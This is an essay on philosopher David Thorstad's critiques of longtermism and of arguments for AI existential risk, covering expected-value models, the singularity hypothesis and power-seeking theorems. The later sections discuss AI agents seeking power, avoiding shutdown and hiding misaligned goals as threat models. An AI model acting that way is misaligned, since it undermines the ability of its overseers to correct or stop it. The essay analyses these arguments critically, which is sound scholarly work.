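# David Thorstad among the critics of longtermism and AI existential risk

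## Longtermism and Thorstad's position inside its research community

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Much of his academic writing is about bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time, memory and information ought to reason. In his other research programme, a series of papers and blog posts, he argues against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He began the series while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where his colleagues included some of the best-known defenders of longtermism.

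### The case for putting the far future first

Longtermism is centered in effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. The movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes it as both a research project and a global movement. Ten or fifteen years ago, effective altruists typically recommended cheap, well-tested health measures such as malaria nets. Many still do, but others have come to think that people not yet born account for most of the total good at stake.

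Longtermists differ a good deal in how much they claim. In October 2025 Thorstad described the range to Jacob Haimes, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. The minimal version, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher William MacAskill, is only that improving the long-term future is one of the important moral priorities of the present. A person can accept that and still give most of their money to people who are poor today. Strong longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is by far the most important thing anyone can do now, ahead of work on poverty, disease or the treatment of animals. Thorstad directs his criticism at the strong version, and he told Haimes that he finds longtermism more plausible the weaker it gets.

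When longtermists give practical advice, they talk mostly about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity later recovered, because the loss would not be permanent. Thorstad says that people in the longtermist community worry most about artificial intelligence and next about pandemics.

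Why would anyone rank a small reduction in such a risk above saving people who are dying now? The usual answer runs through expected value: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a donor has $1 million. Thorstad puts the price of saving a life today at about $5,000, so the money would save roughly 200 people. Now suppose that the future could hold 10<sup>40</sup> people (a number he uses for illustration), and that the same million, spent on preventing extinction, would raise the chance of that future by only 10<sup>-20</sup>, or one in a hundred billion billion. Then

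10<sup>40</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> expected lives,

against 200. The donor's guess about the probability could be a hundred million billion times too high and the far future would still win, with 1,000 expected lives.

This reasoning rests on four assumptions. Two are ethical: that a life that never begins is a loss on the same scale as a death, and that this loss should be multiplied by a probability even when that probability is far too small to measure. The other two concern the numbers: that the future would be as large as claimed if humanity survived the present danger, and that a donation would raise the chance of survival by the tiny amount claimed. Most people who dislike the conclusion attack the ethical assumptions. Thorstad mostly leaves those unchallenged and disputes the numbers.

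A lot of money depends on who is right. Thorstad told Haimes that effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as saving lives at $5,000 each to AI safety. Haimes made his own tally for Open Philanthropy, which provided more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024. He estimated that it gave about $136 million to AI safety that year and still gave about twice as much to global health and wellbeing.

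### The institute and the career

The Global Priorities Institute was a research centre at Oxford for philosophers, economists and, later, psychologists. By its own account, it opened in 2018 to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, and to interest other academics in them. Its first director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose biography at The Portobello Bookshop dates her term from 2017 to 2022. The economist Eva Vivalt announced in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. When Vivalt resigned, the philosopher Adam Bales was to act as interim director. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and its staff left a history and a publication list online. The list includes many papers that defend longtermism or are at least friendly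 to it, as well as five by Thorstad that each argue against some part of the case for it.

Thorstad received his doctorate from Harvard in May 2020 and started as a postdoctoral fellow at the institute that July. He stayed until August 2023, when he moved to Vanderbilt as an assistant professor. He told Haimes that at first "it was mostly a job". He wanted to work with Greaves, whom he regards as one of the best philosophers alive, and the post involved working on longtermism. He has continued because he thinks the idea is influential and that it is important to get it right. His CV lists a talk at a longtermism workshop in Oxford in March 2019 and a visiting fellowship at the institute that summer, so he knew what the job involved when he took it. But he was not a believer who became disillusioned there, though readers often expect that of a critic with his employment record.

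In 2022, while still on the institute's staff, he started a blog called *Ineffective Altruism*. He renamed it *Reflective Altruism* after finding the original name harsher than he had intended and misleading about the blog's contents. He uses it mainly to explain academic papers, his own and other people's, in series of long posts.

He also edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, a political philosopher who is now also at Vanderbilt. Oxford University Press published the book in 2025, and it is free to read online. It is the first peer-reviewed collection on the subject, with thirty chapters after the introduction. In the first, "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill argue, roughly, that the value of an action and what we ought to do both depend mainly on effects in the far future. A few chapters later, Charlotte Unruh argues against any moral duty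 to make the future go best. Thorstad has no chapter of his own in the book.

Thorstad's own book, *Beyond Longtermism*, appears still to be a manuscript. He was writing it by the end of 2024, when he mentioned "potential publishers", and in October 2025 he told Haimes it was his next project. He wants to make many fairly modest objections rather than rely on a single fatal flaw, and to end with a short case for working on nearer problems. Vanderbilt University's notice for a two-day workshop on the manuscript, also titled *Beyond Longtermism*, billed it as the first scholarly monograph to weigh longtermism systematically against short- and medium-term alternatives. Thorstad offered the draft to anyone who wrote to him. In March 2026, the Center for Philosophy of Science, where he was then a visiting fellow, published *New Episode of Conversations at the Center*. His biography in that announcement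 lists only two books, *Essays on Longtermism* and *Inquiry under Bounds*, his monograph on bounded rationality. No publisher or publication date for *Beyond Longtermism* has come to light since.

### What he grants and what he doubts

In 2023 Thorstad told effective altruists that he accepts, or is sympathetic to, four views that many of them hold:

- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are.
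- Totalism: one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater total of wellbeing, so that an extra happy person makes the world better, other things equal.
- Expected value maximisation: when outcomes are uncertain, choose the option with the highest expected value.
- Fanaticism: however good a sure thing is, and however tiny a probability, there is some prize so large that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure thing.

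"Fanaticism" is a technical term here, and philosophers who defend the view use the word for their own position. These four views supply nearly all the ethics behind the donor's calculation. Totalism is her reason for counting the 10<sup>40</sup>, and fanaticism is her reason for not dismissing the 10<sup>-20</sup> as too small to matter. Thorstad recalled in *Blog update* (2024) that when he came to Oxford in 2020, people widely thought that a set of views like this led almost inevitably to longtermism, and he has since been trying to show that it does not.

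He has become less sure about fanaticism, and by October 2025 he was telling Haimes that he did not know where he stood on it. He would understand anyone who wanted to reject it, but he thinks doing so creates serious problems. One way to reject it is to cap how much value a world can have. But if a world of 10 billion people already has half the maximum value, then 10<sup>297</sup> more people, or any larger number, could add no more value than the first 10 billion did, which looks arbitrary. Another way is to ignore very small probabilities. He thinks there is something right in that, but nobody has found it easy to say how to do it without creating other problems. His change of mind does little to weaken his case against longtermism. The donor's calculation would be weaker if fanaticism were false, but his arguments against her did not assume that it was.

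Thorstad doubts longtermism and the claim that humanity now faces a high level of existential risk, but he rejects neither outright. He thinks the risk is "a lot lower than people think" but not zero, and he sympathizes with the idea that the future matters. In *The scope of longtermism*, a talk from his Oxford years, he even granted that a philanthropist with no prior attachment to any cause "could do far worse than funding a longtermist cause". He disputed how far this point extends to other decisions people make.

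Some longtermists have asked the same question. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard case for longtermism rests on a small set of risks and a small set of choices, and ask how much further it reaches. (Their "minimal" refers to the range of decisions, while the minimal version described above concerns how much priority the future gets. A strong longtermist could be minimal in their sense.) So on scope, Thorstad was disagreeing with his colleagues about a question they regarded as open.

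### Three kinds of insider

People who write about Thorstad tend to mention that he worked at the institute, sometimes to his credit and sometimes as a reason for suspicion. But "insider" can mean someone who has received money from the movement's institutions or donors, someone who shares its moral premises, or someone who takes part in its discussions, and a person can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

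Thorstad has been open about his funding from effective altruists. He told Haimes that they had provided most of the money for his postdoc and that he had taken many such grants, including from Open Philanthropy. He said he was then on a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money he described as coming from Silicon Valley. The same fund had earlier paid for his work on "What power-seeking theorems do not show", a paper against one of the leading arguments for existential risk from AI. His CV also lists $40,000 and £20,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism for events he ran with co-organisers, and $24,460 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for a summer diversity programme. The institute relied on the same circle of donors. Open Philanthropy at one point recommended £2,395,000 for its running costs, on top of earlier support. Thorstad has held a post at Vanderbilt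 since August 2023, so the movement no longer funds his job, though it still funds some of his projects.

Thorstad's smallest grant was for his blog. In *Reflective Altruism*, a request on the funding site Manifund, he asked for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting and other costs. He warned donors that if they believed existential risk to be very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born". Within twelve hours, Austin Chen of Manifund had given him $2,000. Chen said he disagreed with Thorstad on many points but thought it good for someone to keep longtermist causes honest. He especially liked that Thorstad was thoughtful and responsive to feedback.

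Thorstad told Haimes that when very large funders come into a small field at one end, everybody is soon saying what those funders want to hear. Readers can fairly apply that standard to his own work. He does not seem to be flattering his funders, since he says openly that they should spend less on existential risk. Chen's reasons raise a subtler worry. Donors who pay for criticism will probably pay for the kind they find congenial, and a patient critic who shares their ethics is more congenial than an angry one who does not. That could well affect which critics can afford to keep writing. It does not affect whether a given argument of Thorstad's is sound, and anyone can check his arguments because they are in print.

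By his own account, Thorstad shares longtermists' moral premises, though he has recently expressed some hesitation about fanaticism. His work is therefore what philosophers would call internal criticism, which accepts an opponent's basic assumptions and disputes what follows from them. External criticism rejects those assumptions, or targets the people, interests and institutions behind a view. The distinction depends on what the critic assumes, not on whether the critic has personal or financial ties to effective altruism. Longtermists cannot dismiss internal criticism by saying that they and the critic have different values. However, a reader who thinks totalism is false will learn from Thorstad what totalists should believe, but not whether to be one.

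Thorstad helped organise eight of the institute's workshops between 2020 and 2023. He has also spoken at effective altruist conferences in Oxford, Singapore and Cambridge, refereed work for Open Philanthropy, and won prizes for posts on the movement's online forum, where he was still commenting in 2026. But when a forum reader asked in 2023 why he did not publish his whole blog there, he replied that he was not an effective altruist and needed to keep some distance, both in the readers he answered to and in how others saw him. He was happy for others to repost what they liked.

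## His arguments from shared premises and the replies to them

The donor in the earlier calculation assumed that if humanity survives its present danger, the enormous future follows. Thorstad's best-known argument starts from the likelihood that other dangers will come later.

### The value of surviving one century

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad addresses people who hold two views at once. The first, existential risk pessimism, is that humanity now faces a high level of existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The second, the astronomical value thesis, is that reducing existential risk has astronomically large expected value. Thorstad argues that pessimism counts against the astronomical value thesis, even though a likely threat is usually more worth preventing than an unlikely one.

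He begins with a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*,

which comes to 4*v* when *r* is 20%. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century plus whatever they can expect afterwards, which is worth *v*/*r* in total. So the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, and the risk has cancelled out. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. A higher risk makes the cut bigger, but it shortens the future by the same factor.

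Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only *v*, the value of a hundred years of life for billions of people. That is a great deal, but far less than 10<sup>40</sup> lives. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of *v*, and that lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

He then tries assumptions more favorable to the pessimist. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, the same 10% cut is worth 4.5*v* at 20% risk but 49,950*v* at 0.2% risk, so the optimist gains far more from growth than the pessimist does. If the action instead lowers the risk by a tenth in every century forever, it is worth five-ninths of *v* at 20% risk.

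Assuming the time of perils hypothesis does rescue the pessimist's case. This is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives this period. If the danger lasts only this century and the risk afterwards is *s*, survivors can expect *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*, and the gain becomes *frv*/*s*. With a later risk of 0.01% per century, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*, or two thousand times the original figure.

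The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the later risk. Thorstad's own examples start at two centuries, which gives 160*v*, because humanity also has to survive the second one. These are his figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20% until the danger ends:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
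| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second is almost certain to die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Will the danger pass?

So the pessimist needs a reason to expect the risk to fall roughly two-thousandfold, and soon. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's stake in survival, so joining a world government could make survival at most twenty times more important to it. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk dwindles away.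 But he models the risk as caused by consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology, and he assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Other writers hope that settling space will reduce the risk. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. A few colonists on Mars seem unlikely to hold out against a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

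In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He says the argument needs more space than a paper allows. This is a large omission, because it leaves the most important argument unanswered for anyone who thinks AI is both the greatest danger and the most likely way out of danger.

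Thorstad concludes that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objects that this is not enough. Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to longtermism, points out that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The figures above bear him out. Take someone who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives 1% to its falling to 0.01% after this century. For this person a 10% cut is worth

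0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 200*v* ≈ 2.1*v*,

about 21 times what it was worth without the 1%. Nearly all of that comes from a scenario this person thinks is almost certainly false. The credence would have to drop below one in 2,000 before the hopeful scenario added less than 0.1*v*, and if future centuries are worth more than this one, it would have to drop further.

Thorstad answered in December 2025 with a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The "gambit" is to respond to doubts about a claim by giving it a modest probability, without offering new evidence for it. He says anyone can do this for any claim. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, on which our descendants will all spend their lives in ropes, listening to Christmas carols that never stop. This would make the future terrible, but Thorstad would give it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>.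 He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they compete with one another and cannot all be true. The time of perils hypothesis is also detailed. It requires that risk is very high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 10<sup>-15</sup>.

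Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and had used the 1% as an illustration for readers who roughly shared his view of the odds, not to persuade anyone who thought the probability negligible. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he wrote "inconclusive" so that they could settle on a probability for themselves.

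An earlier version of Thorstad's paper called the hypothesis "probably false" and drew conclusions from that about the importance of existential risk. Chappell is right that these don't follow, because "probably false" is compatible with a credence of 1%, or of 30%. But his point about expected value gives no reason to choose 1% over one in a million. They still disagree about how low the credence should be and who has to argue for it. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the strong claim. Chappell thinks this biases the debate, since people differ about which claims are strong. He finds it extreme to be nearly certain that superintelligent AI could not make the world much safer, and he recommends the researcher Carl Shulman's case that civilisation could become stable.

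The comparison with carols is unfair to the hypothesis in at least two ways. Pessimists, to whom the paper was addressed, already accept the part of the hypothesis that says risk is high now. And people generally want to stay alive, so they will work to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is working to bring about the carols.

A commenter under Chappell's post suggested that the risk need not collapse. If it is about 1/*n* in the *n*th century, nobody has to claim an implausibly low risk for any particular century, and the expected length of the future is still infinite. This is correct, but the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk starts at 20% and falls to one in six, then one in seven, and so on for a billion years, and if every century has the same value, then a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only about 1.5*v*. A pessimist still needs the risk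 to fall faster, or centuries to become much more valuable, to get to 200*v*.

### Shedding zeroes

In his post on the gambit, Thorstad also explains how the many modest objections in his book manuscript are meant to work together, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". Longtermists say their best options are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and each objection is meant to remove a few of those orders of magnitude.

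The donor with $1 million, for example, expected her money to save 10<sup>20</sup> lives if spent on preventing extinction and 200 if spent on saving people now. One objection that made the far future a thousand times less valuable would not change her choice. Six such objections together would reduce the first figure to 100, and she should then give the money to the poor.

Chappell replies that even if a donor is 99% convinced by an objection, the remaining 1% keeps the expected value from falling by more than a factor of a hundred. Thorstad answers that longtermists cannot keep accepting such discounts. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and who also replied to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gave a 0.01% chance to an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, which still left an expected 10<sup>48</sup>. Three days later he argued that anyone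 unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as though it were true. Each discount looks tolerable alone, but a dozen hundredfold discounts, if independent, cut the expected value by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>. If the objections tend to be right or wrong together, one cannot simply multiply the discounts, and Thorstad would have to show how far they overlap.

He also thinks that longtermists need their case to succeed by a wide margin. Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, and Bradley Monton sets the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup>. A longtermist's best scenario may stay above that threshold if it depends on one uncertain assumption, but it may fall below if it depends on a long chain of them. And when Greaves and MacAskill argue that far-future benefits outweigh people's other moral duties, they rely on those benefits being much larger than those of the alternatives.

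In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad describes three other things that can shrink the long-run value of an action. Its effects may fade quickly, its good and bad effects may be so hard to predict that they cancel out in expectation, or nobody may have thought of an action with very good long-run effects. He argues that these problems are common, so far-future benefits greatly outweigh nearer ones in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose.

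Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked effective altruists whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad. The economist Philip Trammell replied that all of Thorstad's important arguments had been refuted before he wrote them, and gave this paper of Thorstad's as an example. Greaves and MacAskill had already compared a gift to the best charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, with a gift to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation for tracking asteroids. They estimated that the asteroid gift does more than twice as much good in the long run as the GiveWell gift does in the short run. If so, anyone deciding where to give a dollar has at least one option whose far-future benefits are larger than the short-run benefits of any option, no matter how many other options have long-run effects that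 fade or wash out.

Thorstad granted that longtermism may well have held when the US Congress funded an asteroid search called the Spaceguard Survey. He later wrote that such cases are "more special than they may appear". This does not answer Trammell, whose argument needs only one good option that is available whenever somebody donates money. But Trammell's argument applies only to donations, and it assumes that the future is worth a lot. If the risk from other causes stays at 20% per century, a world that escapes an asteroid can expect only about four more centuries after this one.

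Trammell adds that almost all longtermists think other causes, chiefly AI, are better still. The case for work on AI risk may hardly depend on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that spending would save 80,000 expected lives, even without counting future people. At $5,000 a life, the same money would save 200,000 people today. A moderately higher estimate of the chance of averting catastrophe would reverse the order, so Thorstad also has to dispute how dangerous AI is.

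### The singularity hypothesis

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. I. J. Good put the idea forward in the 1960s, reasoning that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that this accelerating growth would follow.

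Exponential growth doubles a quantity at regular intervals, but most defenders have had in mind something faster. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first took a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, the quantity would pass every finite level within two years. World population grew in roughly this way for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

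Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. First, it is an extraordinary claim, so it needs a great deal of evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put in vastly more money and labour. Third, a single slow step can hold up self-improvement however fast the other steps become. Fourth, computing runs into physical limits. Fifth, intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies hardware capacity about 33 million times, and Thorstad asks what it could mean for machines to have become 33 million times more intelligent.

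He distinguishes the hypothesis from weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Defenders may prefer to fall back on one of these. But the dramatic consequences, in which machines control humanity's fate, were supposed to follow from machines becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Defenders who give up that claim need a new argument for those consequences.

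Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find is less secure than some of his others, because progress need not slow if research effort grows. Chips kept improving because that effort grew, and machines that could do research might make it grow much faster. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his point concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research machines could supply.

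The point about slow steps depends on how much of the work machines take over. Suppose research consists of steps done one after another. If machines did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. With 90% done instantly it would go ten times as fast, and with 99% a hundred times. So slow steps prevent a dramatic speedup until machines do nearly all the work. Thorstad has granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, so he cannot simply assume that people will keep a large share of the work.

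This leaves the question more open than he suggests when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". But the hypothesis says that the acceleration will continue over several orders of magnitude, and even a period of real acceleration would not prove that, just as decades of data did not prove von Foerster's curve right.

AI could also be dangerous without any of this. Thorstad uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's statement of the main alternative argument. In Carlsmith's version, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans, and eventually this will leave humanity permanently powerless. Agents could become that capable gradually. An intelligence explosion would make things worse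 mainly by leaving people less time to correct mistakes.

### Would AI agents seek power?

Carlsmith's argument draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that people use this name for claims of very different strength. Power would plausibly help most agents achieve their goals, but it is harder to show that they would pursue it, because agents care about several things at once. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

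The usual informal argument for it is that developers will fail to give AI the right goals. Thorstad agrees that they will fail to some extent, but argues that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals without being a threat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chat model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are much less likely to misunderstand instructions so badly.

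This is weak evidence, because a system with bad goals would have given the same answer. Thorstad himself observes in the same paper that such a system would have an incentive to hide its goals. The reply shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but not whether an agent with real power would act on that knowledge.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they show that for most ways of assigning rewards to possible situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open. If there are four final situations, one of which is being shut down, and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are assigned to them at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time. With a hundred situations, it would get the highest reward one time in a hundred, so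 most reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that they only conjecture that agents would go on to seize resources at everyone else's expense. He also objects that "power" in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, which would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

He also thinks the threat might be easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would then choose to enter it. If that is right, designers have a simple fix. But if a clever agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

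His most important objection is that an agent's values are not assigned at random. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two outcomes on paper does not make it likely that he could easily have become a criminal. Nor does adding blackmail and murder to the list, so that most ways of assigning the values favour a crime. Likewise, if an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training would accept being shut down, that is not simply luck.

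In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Thorstad's earlier paper on the theorems and defends part of what Thorstad attacks. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He then considers an agent whose goals are completely unknown, and proves that if one choice makes available everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to take the first.

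Real choices are rarely so simple, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we know so little about. An agent that is happy with almost anything wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few rare successes. His results predict little in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power has serious drawbacks and nobody can hope to dominate. They predict much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. This makes the growth dispute relevant again, because one system is more likely to get such a chance if it becomes far more capable than everyone else.

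Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he says it is unclear whether aligning them will be hard, so he does not rebut Thorstad's objection about trained values. But he also says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad gives good reasons to think that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but a donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets needs to know how probable it is, and the failure of the existing proofs does not make that probability small. His reply to the time of perils hypothesis ran into the same difficulty.

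## His academic manner and what it has achieved

Thorstad's papers tend to leave open how probable the disputed claim is, which a donor would want to know. He does this on purpose, because of his views about what an academic paper is for.

### What he will answer

In December 2024 a forum reader, Jonas Hallgren, asked why Thorstad's paper on power-seeking AI ignored later work on the subject. Thorstad replied that a paper should treat one topic in depth, so a different argument needs a different paper. He added that he chooses which arguments to answer mostly by whether their authors can get them into top journals and conferences. He wrote that academics distrust arguments that have not appeared there and that "there is little career value in addressing them".

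Thorstad took up the singularity hypothesis because two prominent philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, had defended it. In his interview with Haimes for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he recalled that the hypothesis already seemed to be losing popularity when he chose it around 2021, but that it was then the only argument for existential risk from AI with enough academic weight to merit a response. He chose Alexander Turner's theorems because they had appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He disagrees with Turner and colleagues on many points, but he told Hallgren that their results are "mathematically sophisticated and academically rigorous".

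He said that an earlier paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, was neither. He cut his discussion of the paper from the version he sent to a journal, since academic readers would assume its argument was bad before they read it. He kept the discussion in a longer version because he knew the paper had influenced some effective altruists.

Hallgren had asked in particular about an evolutionary argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, roughly that competition will favour AI systems that look after their own interests. Thorstad said he would gladly discuss such arguments once they reached leading venues, but that they were "a good ways off yet" and he doubted they would get there.

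There are decent reasons for a rule like this. People send Thorstad blog posts and Discord chats and ask why he has not refuted them, and nobody could answer everything. An argument written out in full is also easier to assess fairly. He holds himself to the same standard by sending his own papers to expert referees. The rule covers only his papers, and on his blog he has discussed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and what Ord and MacAskill say about engineered pandemics.

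Still, where an argument appeared is a poor guide to whether it is true or how many people act on it. Hallgren traced the worries he had in mind to writing such as *What failure looks like*, an online essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about people gradually losing control of AI. By October 2025 Thorstad had written only two papers on AI risk, and he told Haimes that they covered the only two areas where the arguments were good enough for a high-level response. Someone could accept both papers and still have their original reasons for entering AI safety.

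The rule also makes it hard to tell who has answered whom, because longtermists can think they answered Thorstad long ago while he is still waiting for a reply. When Mathers asked in May 2025 whether anyone had replied to him, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to an online response by Carl Shulman. Thorstad regards forum writing as public outreach, and doubts that the research behind it exists until somebody writes it up as a paper.

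He also keeps his own probabilities out of his papers, which puzzles effective altruists, who often state theirs. In his exchange with Chappell, Thorstad explained that he does not think his papers justify any particular number. If he ended one by putting the time of perils hypothesis at 10<sup>-100</sup>, he said, readers would rightly object and referees would make him remove it. He tries to be more precise when he writes for effective altruists. A donor who reads only his journal papers therefore can't tell whether he thinks the hypothesis is unlikely or practically impossible.

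### Is criticism a compliment?

Effective altruists sometimes find Thorstad's papers one-sided, but he says academic philosophers more often think he is too kind. "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" is about errors that inflate the value of reducing such risks. In the draft he submitted, Thorstad wrote that correcting the errors would, under many assumptions, leave that value "far from astronomical". A referee complained that this was too weak, because the only assumptions worth considering were those that made the value extremely small. Thorstad rewrote the sentence to say that, under many assumptions, work on nearer problems would be more valuable.

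Thorstad says that when leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism, the usual reason is that a referee or editor thinks the views he criticizes are too poor to deserve comment. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems. Thorstad, the only source for the decision letter, quotes the editor as calling the arguments he was criticizing a mixture of "silly napkin-math", speculative metaphysics and formal work on learning agents, of which only a small part could count as philosophy of computer science. The editor was partly objecting that the paper didn't suit the journal, but also worried that "publishing a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy" to their scientific appearance.

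The editor saw Thorstad's charity toward his opponents as a choice with consequences, while people who praise it usually treat it as good manners. Readers take a careful refutation in a good journal as a sign that the argument was worth refuting, and that may help a bad argument more than the refutation hurts it.

This worry is reasonable for an obscure theory, but much less convincing for arguments that already guide a lot of philanthropic spending. Donors will go on acting on those arguments whether or not philosophers of science discuss them. And the rejected paper did lead to serious work, since Tarsney answered it in 2025 with theorems of his own.

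### Race science and Scott Alexander

Thorstad's tone is sharper online. He told Chappell that philosophers "are not enthusiastic about trivialities". In an exchange about who had spoken at Manifest, a forecasting conference, he listed four years of controversial guests and added, "Surely you know this? You've been there." On his blog, he also writes about subjects that his papers don't cover, such as how billionaire donors got their money and a magazine's investigation of sexual harassment in the movement. Much of this writing is external criticism.

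One series is about "human biodiversity", a set of claims about inherited differences between races, particularly in intelligence. Thorstad calls it the latest version of race science. In October 2024 he wrote about Scott Alexander, whose blogs *Slate Star Codex* and *Astral Codex Ten* have many readers among effective altruists. Thorstad opened the post with an email Alexander allegedly sent to an acquaintance, and drew six conclusions from it about Alexander's views.

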